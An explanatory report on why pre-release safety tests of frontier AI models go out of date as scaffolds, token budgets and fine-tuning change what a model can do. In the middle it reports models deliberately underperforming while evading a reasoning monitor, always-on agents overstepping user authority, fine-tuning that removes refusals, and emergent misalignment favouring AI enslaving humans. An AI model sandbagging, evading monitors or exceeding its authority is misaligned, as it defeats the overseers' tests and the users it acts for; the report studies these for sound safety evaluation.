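# Testing AI models at release and how their capabilities change afterwards

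## What does a test at release actually establish?

A release test is the set of evaluations that a developer runs on an AI model shortly before its planned release and uses to decide whether to release it. For the most capable models, it covers dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. It also covers how the model tends to behave and how strong its safeguards against misuse are. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, says that its members' automated comparisons with earlier models take days. A closer study of a model near a danger threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings are troubling. Developers, customers and regulators then rely on the result for as long as the model is in use, even though the model, the software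 around it and the skill of its users keep changing.

### From training run to product

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of development. The developer collects and filters data, then pre-trains a base model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples, or rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and alternates this with testing until the results are satisfactory. The developer then integrates the model into a product, releases it, and monitors and updates it over a long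 period, often with more fine-tuning (further training on a relatively small set of examples).

How a model behaves when it runs depends on several parts besides its weights. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's messages. *Tools* let the model search the web, run code or operate a computer. The *scaffold*, or harness, is software that calls the model repeatedly, passes the result of each step to the next, keeps notes and connects the tools. It turns a model that answers questions into an agent that carries out tasks. The *computing budget* is the amount of computation the model may use on a task, often counted in tokens (pieces of text). Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a larger budget lets them write more. *Safeguards* against misuse are partly in the weights, as trained refusals, and partly outside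 them, as filters that block harmful requests and answers. The weights and these other parts together form a *configuration*.

Lawyers and engineers make a related distinction between an AI model and an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy documents and found the definitions inconsistent. They propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system consists of one or more models, an interface and the configuration connecting them. Under these definitions, a system prompt or a searchable database is part of the system, while an adapter, a small set of extra weights produced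 by fine-tuning, is part of the model. Filters can be part of either, depending on whether they contain trained parameters.

The line between model and system matters because the EU AI Act gives separate duties to providers of models and providers of systems. A recital to the Act states that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. One company can therefore owe duties for a model while another owes duties for the service it has built on that model. How large a change must be to create new duties is a further legal question. According to Sun and colleagues, a Chinese court used the same line to place blame in the AlienChat case. It convicted an application's developers over obscene output because their own system-level components had drawn it out of the underlying model. A release test of that model alone would not have covered those components.

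### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at a task when it tried, while its propensities are its tendencies to behave in certain ways. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains. Safeguard tests measure how well a model's safeguards hold when someone tries to get past them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* includes general attempts to defeat all safeguards with adversarial prompts, and narrower checks, such as whether a model gives out information useful for creating new pathogens.

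Results of these tests go out of date differently. A capability result can expire without any change to the weights, because someone finds a better way to use them. The error is lopsided: a success in testing shows that the model can do the task, but a later and better attempt can overturn a failure. (Success on a test may still not carry over to messy real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release often overstate a system's practical usefulness.)

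Propensities can move in either direction, and settings that seem minor affect them. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share rose. Operators do switch reasoning off to save time and money. Because the model was small and Kaplan induced the drift on purpose, the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown, but in this experiment a pass with reasoning on did not guarantee a pass with it off. Propensity testing is also newer than capability testing. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model,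 contains only one propensity assessment, on honesty.

A safeguard test measures how well a model resists the attacks its testers know about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's newest model at the time, reports a safety test using prompts that automated attackers had devised to defeat earlier OpenAI models. Those models refused less often than Astra did, which OpenAI expected because the prompts had been designed to defeat them. Astra's own score is likely to become outdated in the same way once attackers have had months to work on it.

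### A score belongs to one configuration

A test score can be written as a function, S(w, p, t, c). The release test measures this function at one point, S(w₀, p₀, t₀, c₀), with some random error.

| Term | What it covers | What the release test fixes | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Weights, including trained refusals | One checkpoint (a saved stage of training), sometimes an earlier one or a version with fewer refusals | The provider; customers with fine-tuning access; anyone, if the weights are open to download |
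| p | System prompt and other instructions | The testers' own prompts | Every operator and user |
| t | Tools, scaffold and filters | The test harness, often without the product's filters | The provider and anyone who builds on the model |
| c | Computing budget | A chosen level, often the highest on offer | Anyone willing to pay, within the provider's limits |

Even w₀ may not be the exact weights that customers receive. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are exploring testing a nearby checkpoint and then using automated checks to confirm that later training has changed the model little, but these methods are not yet reliable.

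The other terms vary even on simple tests. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research group, found that four popular software libraries word the prompts for these questions differently and use different default settings for randomness. Epoch AI's own runs of one model under different prompts and settings gave averages from 74% to 80%. Chance could explain that spread, because a score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. In another case, a hosting company did not receive the setting for reasoning effort correctly, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

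OpenAI had to explain such differences in public in September 2026. It announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and figures in the announcement changed over the following hours. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies for Fortune magazine. On an internal test of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On a test of exploiting recent software flaws, the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then looked into reversing that change, because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, now gives 5.5%.

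A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, scaffold and evaluation run. In the notation above, those are w, t and random error, and the exploit score adds c. A few points matter little to a score of 80%, but they can halve or double a hallucination rate of 4%. The scaffold can also change a score by much more. ARC-AGI-3 is a test built from unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The organisation behind it measured Astra at 99.9% with a powerful harness and at 63% with its standard one, and each figure is correct for its configuration.

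According to the notes to the launch post, the scores are the highest achieved at any effort level, and OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through its API, where output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. Most of these scores were used to advertise the model rather than to decide whether to release it, but tests for dangerous capabilities depend on the same settings. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a checklist of what to record with a score, including the exact checkpoint, prompt template, thinking mode, output budget and stopping rules. This record lets others audit the result, but it does not guarantee that a rerun will match.

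OpenAI put Astra into a new configuration 26 days after the announcement, when it introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra under a new time-budget setting and handle recurring work across email, text messages and Slack. OpenAI reran selected propensity tests and some safeguard checks for dots and found mostly similar results. But in one new test, the share of runs flagged for moderate overstepping of the user's authority rose from 8.6% to 19.7% when the work was made longer, with ten tasks between the first and the last instead of five.

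For dangerous capabilities, OpenAI referred readers back to the original results. That matters little in cybersecurity, because Astra had already reached "Critical", the top level of the company's risk scale. In biology, Astra was one level lower, at "High", and an agent that works for longer might score differently. Astra was below "High" on AI self-improvement, and the appendix on dots has no capability entry for that subject.

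### Missed ability and added ability

In a test for a dangerous capability, a model passes if its score stays below the level that the developer regards as dangerous. But a decision to release needs a ceiling: the highest score that anyone could reach with the model while it is in use. Let S₀ be the score in the release test, d₀ the release date, and M(d) the highest score over all the configurations that people can put together on date d. Then:

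M(d) − S₀ = (M(d₀) − S₀) + (M(d) − M(d₀))

M(d₀) − S₀ is missed ability, which someone could have elicited on the day of release but the testers did not. M(d) − M(d₀) is added ability, which could be elicited only later. A ceiling like M suits capability tests. For propensities, a more useful measure is how often the model misbehaves in the configurations people actually use.

A test can miss an ability because it measures only performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. Refusals are a common reason for the difference. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions on the hands-on knowledge involved in making biological weapons, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many questions, and its score rose to 90.00% when OpenAI counted every refusal as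 a correct answer. Without refusals, its score would lie somewhere between the two, since it would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

A model could also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. The experiment did not show that Astra underperforms unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

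Testers also miss things when they lack time and access. Charnock and Casper (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers often get little time, information or access to the model. They argue that more of each would reduce false negatives, the dangerous abilities that a test fails to find. The UK AI Security Institute examined how well monitors can follow Astra's reasoning, but OpenAI reports that the short testing time limited the depth of the analysis. The institute also did not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent.

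The fixes for missed abilities therefore need to come before release. They are better elicitation (the effort to bring out the most a model can do), versions of the model that refuse less often, and more time and access for outside testers. Repeating the same test a year later with the same methods would probably miss the same abilities. Even good methods leave some doubt. OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

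Added ability has to be handled differently, because testers at release can't use a scaffold that nobody has written yet. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail at a dangerous task with today's tools and succeed with later ones. Developers can leave a safety margin between the test result and the danger level, or treat the result as valid for a limited period and say when they will test again. Beyond that, they depend on new tests and monitoring. A provider that hosts its own model can also lower M(d) again by tightening filters or withdrawing a version. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, M(d) can only stay level or rise, since nobody can recall the copies.

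A released model can become more capable in four ways. Users get more out of the same weights through better prompts, tools and scaffolds, or more computation. Other people fine-tune the model for their own purposes or to remove its refusals. The provider updates the model or the product around it, sometimes without changing the name, as Kaplan notes. And a system may learn in use, when it stores notes for later tasks or when its outputs are used for further training.

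## How much more can the same model do with better tools and more computation?

Before today's agents existed, researchers were estimating how much a finished model could still improve. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques that improve a model after its first large training run and sorted them into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning.

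Gains from such different techniques are hard to compare because ten points on a maths test and ten points on a general-knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each gain into a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps.

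1. Measure the score p₁ of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
2. Add the technique and measure the new score, p₂.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation at which a model without the technique would score p₂.
4. Divide C′ by C.

They seldom had the scores needed to calculate C′ exactly, so many of their figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, for instance, has 6.7 billion parameters (weights) and was fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on several tests. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

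| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that splits up a task and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
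| Choosing a solution | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. When a technique needed fine-tuning, this typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training. Many organisations can afford these improvements, including ones that can't afford to train a frontier model, as few can.

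Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments for the survey and relied on scores from other people's papers, some with confounding factors. They had little confidence in any single estimate, though they thought the overall picture was informative. A gain of 20 also applies only to the test in question, because a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic while more training helps with almost everything. They also could not say how far the gains from different techniques add up. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into the models they release, so release tests today already include part of what the survey measured.

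### How fixed weights achieve more

A language model computes its next piece of text from its weights and the preceding text, called its *context*. Even when the weights are fixed, a user can change the context, or generate several outputs and keep the best one.

Tools add information to a model's context. A model that multiplies unreliably can call a calculator and use the result. Feedback probably matters more. An agent that runs its own code gets error messages, so it can correct mistakes that would go undetected if it only wrote the code.

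The scaffold determines what information the model receives at each step. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe it as the controller in a feedback loop, because the model retains only what the scaffold includes in its next input. A scaffold that summarises well, retries failed commands and checks an answer before submitting it will therefore get better results from the same weights.

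A model is more likely to solve a task if it can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q at 5%, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. More attempts do not help if the task is beyond the model, because q is then zero. Someone must also be able to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy in hacking, where an exploit either works or does not, but hard for medical advice.

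Longer runs matter because long tasks have many steps, and an agent that stops before finishing them fails the task. *More compute, more capability*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared the tokens agents needed with the time skilled people needed on cybersecurity and software tasks. The number of tokens rose roughly as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that took people ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget is therefore most likely to run out on the longest tasks. Long runs also overflow the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Scaffolds deal with this by *compaction*, replacing older parts of the record with a summary.

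### What larger token budgets add

Until late 2025, giving models a larger token budget rarely changed results on AISI's cyber tests, because they lost track of their work and soon stopped making progress. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI and the security company Irregular in March 2026, showed that this had changed. AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt, and Irregular let them take up to 1,000 turns. Both found that models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens or turns than older models did. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens.

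In a suite of about 70 tasks, 8% is only five or six, but they are among the hardest, which matter most in a test for dangerous abilities. AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. A tester who stops at 2 million tokens to save money could therefore miss abilities that a modestly funded attacker could pay to use.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by AISI researchers, then tested whether the same holds outside cybersecurity. The researchers ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They used the same plain scaffold for every model, ran each task five times in each condition, and allowed unlimited answer submissions. In one condition, a checker told the model whether each answer was right. In the other, the model was told only that its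 answer had been saved. The table compares scores at the budgets that published evaluations typically allow with scores at the study's much higher limits.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
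| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because of the starting point, since some published evaluations already allow millions of tokens. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. In AISI's cyber data, which McFadyen and colleagues also used, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

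The scoring is generous in that a run counts as a success if any of its answers is correct, even when neither the model nor a user could have told which one. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers added 25.2 points with the checker and 9.3 without it. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can test each result, while the lower one is closer to what someone who can't test them could expect.

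Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. They solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, but did not always use fewer tokens. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's.

### From two hours to fourteen

AISI expresses the effect of a larger budget as a change in the *time horizon*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, mostly on software tasks, defines this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task at which an agent succeeds with a chosen probability, where length is the time a human expert takes. To find a horizon, testers run the agent on tasks of many lengths, fit a curve to its success rate, and read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per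 task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Because the horizon is measured in expert time, an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner.

AISI had long used a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models, and acknowledged that this understated what they could do. When it raised the budget to 50 million tokens in its July study, the 80% horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

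Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer regards a cyber horizon of 8 hours as dangerous. A model with the frontier figures passes the test at 2.5 million tokens, where its horizon is a quarter of that threshold. At 50 million tokens, the same weights are well over it. If the horizon rises as a power of the budget between those two points, the exponent is log 7 / log 20, or about 0.65, and the model crosses the threshold at around 21 million tokens. A customer could therefore take the model past the threshold after release just by letting it run for longer, without changing the model itself.

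The sevenfold rise, from 2 hours to 14, equals about 2.8 doublings (log₂ 7). In February 2026, AISI estimated one doubling every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, which would make the rise equal to 13 months of frontier progress. Progress has since sped up. For models of the past year, The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives AISI's doubling times as 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days at 50 million. At the 2.5-million-token rate, the rise equals six to eight months of progress, which is how long a developer who always tests at that budget would wait for new models to reach 14 hours. At the 50-million-token rate, it equals about four months, so the frontier at that budget stood at 2 hours roughly four months ago.

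The two rates also imply that the gap is widening with each generation of models. If both trends continued at the middle of their ranges, the ratio between the two horizons would double about every three and a half months. Few trends this steep last long, but a correction factor calculated from last year's models would probably be too small for current ones.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more in May, and the longest was 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task the agents attempted in it. In May the institute also reported that GPT-5.5 solved five of those six tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of 2 hours at that budget. Estimates near the upper end of a suite's task lengths depend heavily on how the curve is fitted. Still, a separate study by the firm Lyptus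 Research also found a longer horizon with a larger budget. In its tests of GPT-5.3 Codex on offensive cyber tasks, the 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget went from 2 to 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

### Where more computation or more tools did not help

On HealthBench, every model's performance levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. But the plateau applies only to longer runs. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of HealthBench conversations that met their pass mark rose from 50% to 78%. The models could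 often give a better answer, but the benchmark's grader was needed to pick it out, and a patient would not have that grader.

Long runs also lose their advantage over fresh starts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents on open-ended programming problems using Elo ratings, the scale chess players use. After the first few compactions, the agents improved no faster than they would have by starting over and keeping the best result, whereas expert human contestants learned as they went. On one packing puzzle, splitting a total of 100 million tokens into three sessions scored 264 Elo points higher than using one long session and 355 points higher than using ten short ones. More computation still improved results, but how it was divided also mattered.

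Adding tools can make an agent worse. *EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) kept the models fixed and gave them more resources in stages, up to 520 tools, 42 written procedures called skills, and 62 specialist agents to which a lead agent could hand work. After each stage, the agents were retested on earlier tasks. They failed some that they had solved before, even though everything needed for those tasks was still available. The paper's summary table puts the largest relative losses at 5.3% for tools, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for specialist agents, while its opening figure gives 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%. The exact sizes are therefore uncertain, but both sets of results show the largest loss for specialist agents. With more specialists to choose from, the lead agent often stopped calling the ones it needed. Zhang and colleagues cite another case, in which the software company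 Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

In the same experiments, however, agents with the full catalogue of tools passed 30.2% of 454 office tasks, while agents given only the tools each task required passed 26.0%. The agents with the full catalogue also used nearly three times as many tokens. A bigger toolset can therefore raise the overall pass rate while causing agents to fail some tasks they used to pass.

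These losses, like product changes that lower quality, matter a great deal to a business that relies on an agent. They are less reassuring about danger, because a bad configuration does not reduce the most a model can do, and someone who wants to misuse the model can try several toolsets and keep whichever works best.

### The same model under newer scaffolds

Few studies retest a model with newer software after it has been on the market for some time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, February 2026) compared METR's own general-purpose scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their models. Opus 4.5, then about three months old, ran under Claude Code, and GPT-5, about six months old, ran under Codex. Neither product made a significant difference to the models' time horizons. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold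 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Raising the token limit for Opus 4.5 under Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its horizon.

Other comparisons show large effects. Zhang and colleagues collected cases in which the same model was tested with different scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, another software test, Grok 4 scored 58.6% with a public scaffold and between 72% and 75% with its developer's own. On a smaller version of that test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold made for software work and 34% with a generalist one. GPT-5.4 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% on a command-line benchmark after an automated process repeatedly rewrote its scaffold. Some of these figures come from leaderboards and company reports, where budgets and settings may also have differed,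 so they are weaker evidence than METR's side-by-side runs.

Different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement. METR's plain scaffolds were already good and came with generous budgets, so a polished product could add little. Moving from a poor or ill-suited scaffold to a good one can double a score. The effect also seems to depend on the strength of the model. *RoadmapBench* (2026), which tests long software upgrades, found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.3% under one scaffold and 32.2% under another, while weaker models' scores changed by 3 to 10 points. But the scaffold can matter for strong models too. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports notable improvements when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran in their makers' own scaffolds, where they made 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls as in a minimal one.

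In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a new scaffold could change which tasks an agent solved without raising its overall score, so an agent could become able to do a dangerous task while its average stayed the same. A scaffold can also change how many tokens a model needs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models under three scaffolds, and one of them, Kimi K3, needed 2.6 million tokens per solved task under the most basic scaffold and 1.3 million under another. For an attacker with a fixed sum to spend, that difference is equivalent to doubling the budget. Scaffolds affect safety testing as well. Testers usually obtain safety benchmark scores by questioning a model directly, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) showed that these scores do not carry over to the same model inside a scaffold.

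The comparisons suggest that a new scaffold adds little to a frontier model that testers have already elicited well, and a lot to one that they have not. There is little evidence on the case that matters most, in which outsiders deliberately try to improve a model's dangerous skill. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that most audits of frontier models overlook this case. Hacking is well suited to such improvement because an attacker can easily tell whether a change worked and can make money if it did.

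### Would strong elicitation and a safety margin be enough?

Developers could reasonably reply that they can elicit as much capability as possible before release, leave a safety margin below the danger level for later gains, and then rely on the result.

The first half of the reply is largely right about token budgets. The increase from 2 to 14 hours is missed ability, as the previous section used the term, because anyone, including the testers, could have spent 50 million tokens on release day. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to define a minimum informative one, at which a model has stopped reaching harder tasks. But on its cyber suite, no model had stopped improving at 50 million tokens. When each doubling of the budget improves results by about the same amount, testers can always find a little more, and each further step takes twice as many tokens as the last.

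As prices fall, people can afford to have a model attempt tasks that were too expensive at release. If the price per token fell to a tenth, the same money would buy ten times the tokens. The horizon would then be about 4.5 times as long, assuming that the power relation from the worked example held beyond 50 million tokens, which nobody has shown. This gain would come from the lower price and wouldn't mean that testers had overlooked anything.

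European rules already ask for a margin. The AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models come with a voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can sign as a way of complying. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code, signatories must apply a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and for safeguards that someone circumvents or switches off. Measure 4.2 adds that if the risks will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, the provider must act before it proceeds. An introductory recital says that assessments should consider the software a model may foreseeably run in and the computation available to it in use. (The Code also mentions such computation as a possible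 trigger for lighter tests.)

So the Code covers both missed and added ability. It requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and does not specify a size, unit or method of calculation.

The 8-hour line shows how hard that gap is to fill. To stay below it, a developer who tests at 2.5 million tokens and allows for the sevenfold effect of the larger budget could release only models with a measured horizon below about 70 minutes. A developer who tests at 50 million tokens does not need that correction, but still has to allow for new scaffolds and lower prices. If METR's finding is typical and new scaffolds add almost nothing, a horizon of just under 8 hours would be acceptable. To allow for a tenfold fall in prices at the rate above, the horizon would have to be below 1.8 hours. The difference between those two limits is about three months of frontier progress at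 the pace AISI measured with large budgets. In a competitive market, a developer has a strong incentive to choose the higher limit.

The developer also can't carry a margin over from one subject to another. The right margin for longer runs would be close to zero on HealthBench, but it is a factor of seven on cyber tasks. None of the benchmarks in AISI's study measures help with biological weapons. If extra computation helps because of feedback, slow laboratory work should benefit less than hacking does, but planning and troubleshooting might benefit more. The cyber figures aren't enough to determine this. Many biology tests also report the percentage of questions answered correctly, and there is no obvious way to convert a sevenfold increase in horizon into percentage points. It is also unclear how gains from tools, scaffolds and computation combine. Multiplying the largest estimates for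 each would rule out almost every new model, while using only the largest single estimate might leave too small a margin.

OpenAI has used a simpler kind of margin. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card says the company treated the model as having "High" cyber capability, and switched on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Rounding up like this avoids calculating the size of the margin. It works as long as the next level's safeguards are ready and effective, but it doesn't help once a model has reached the top level.

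A margin is therefore worth having, and good elicitation makes it much easier to set, because the margin then has to cover only later gains. Neither can show how long the result will remain valid, which the Code partly recognises. Measure 7.2 requires a provider to report the margins it used and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. For the model in the example, one such condition might be a public scaffold that lifts its horizon past 8 hours. Another might be a fall in prices that makes a run of 500 million tokens cost what 50 million did on release day.

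## What changes when other people fine-tune a released model?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while better tools and larger budgets leave them as they were at the release test. Customers can fine-tune some closed models through the provider's service, and anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model. Most people do it for ordinary reasons, such as sorting legal documents or improving a model's command of a small language. The new version may be better at the task, but it may also refuse less often or behave differently in unrelated situations. The release test doesn't cover these changes because it was run on the original weights.

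### How a few examples change a large model

Training consists of many small corrections. For each batch of examples, the software calculates a loss, L, which is high when the model gives the desired output a low probability. It then works out how L would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers L:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the list of those slopes, one per weight, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Fine-tuning usually follows the same procedure but starts from the weights of the already trained model.

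Many people train only an adapter. In the most common kind, LoRA, each matrix of weights W stays fixed, and only two thin matrices, B and A, are trained. Their product is added to W, giving W′ = W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W.

Such a small change can have a large effect because the first training run has already supplied most of the model's knowledge and skill. A model that refuses to answer a question often still has the answer in its weights, and post-training has only made refusal more likely. It took comparatively few examples to train the model to refuse, so comparatively few can reverse that training. The examples in a fine-tuning set also tend to change the weights in similar ways, whereas the examples in the first training run are much more varied in their effects. The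 loss is calculated only on the fine-tuning examples, so if these are all helpful answers, every step makes compliance a little more likely and no step protects the refusals.

Teaching a model something it never learned is harder, because the examples must supply the knowledge. Fine-tuning should therefore weaken a refusal more easily than it adds a difficult skill, and the experiments mostly support this.

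### Skills, refusals and unexpected behaviour

Fine-tuning can add a narrow skill with few examples. Choi, Kang and Ahn (*One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, 2026) trained BERT-base, a small and old language model, to recognise false answers to questions. When trained on 500 examples, the model had a median accuracy of 97% over 59 training runs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Soon after companies began to offer fine-tuning of chat models, researchers found that it could weaken the models' safeguards. In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service. Fine-tuning on common, harmless data sets also weakened refusals, though less. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites that work as evidence that people who modify a model can defeat its developer's precautions,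 sometimes by accident.

Later models have the same problem. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a version of the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its scores on general benchmarks held up. The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The fully fine-tuned version, which was also trained in biology, scored above the expert baseline of 20%.

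Changes in propensity are harder to foresee. Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security flaws but did not mention them. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, so the flawed code alone can't explain it. The model seems to have learned something more general about the kind of assistant that would give such code to an unsuspecting user.

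The 20% figure comes from questions chosen because they brought out the behaviour, so it does not measure how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use. But a company that fine-tunes a model to write code will normally test only the code the model writes, and would miss this change. Even a test of the right subject can miss a shift, as Kaplan's experiment with medical advice showed.

### The same recipe can produce different models

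Someone who fine-tunes a model and tests the result learns about that one training run. Choi and colleagues use the term *recipe* for everything that determines the outcome except chance: the base model, the data, the training procedure, the software and the rules for randomness. Chance affects, for example, the order of the examples and the starting values of new weights. They took 36 recipes for detecting false answers and ran each one 59 times (2,124 runs in all), counting a run as failed if its accuracy was below 70%.

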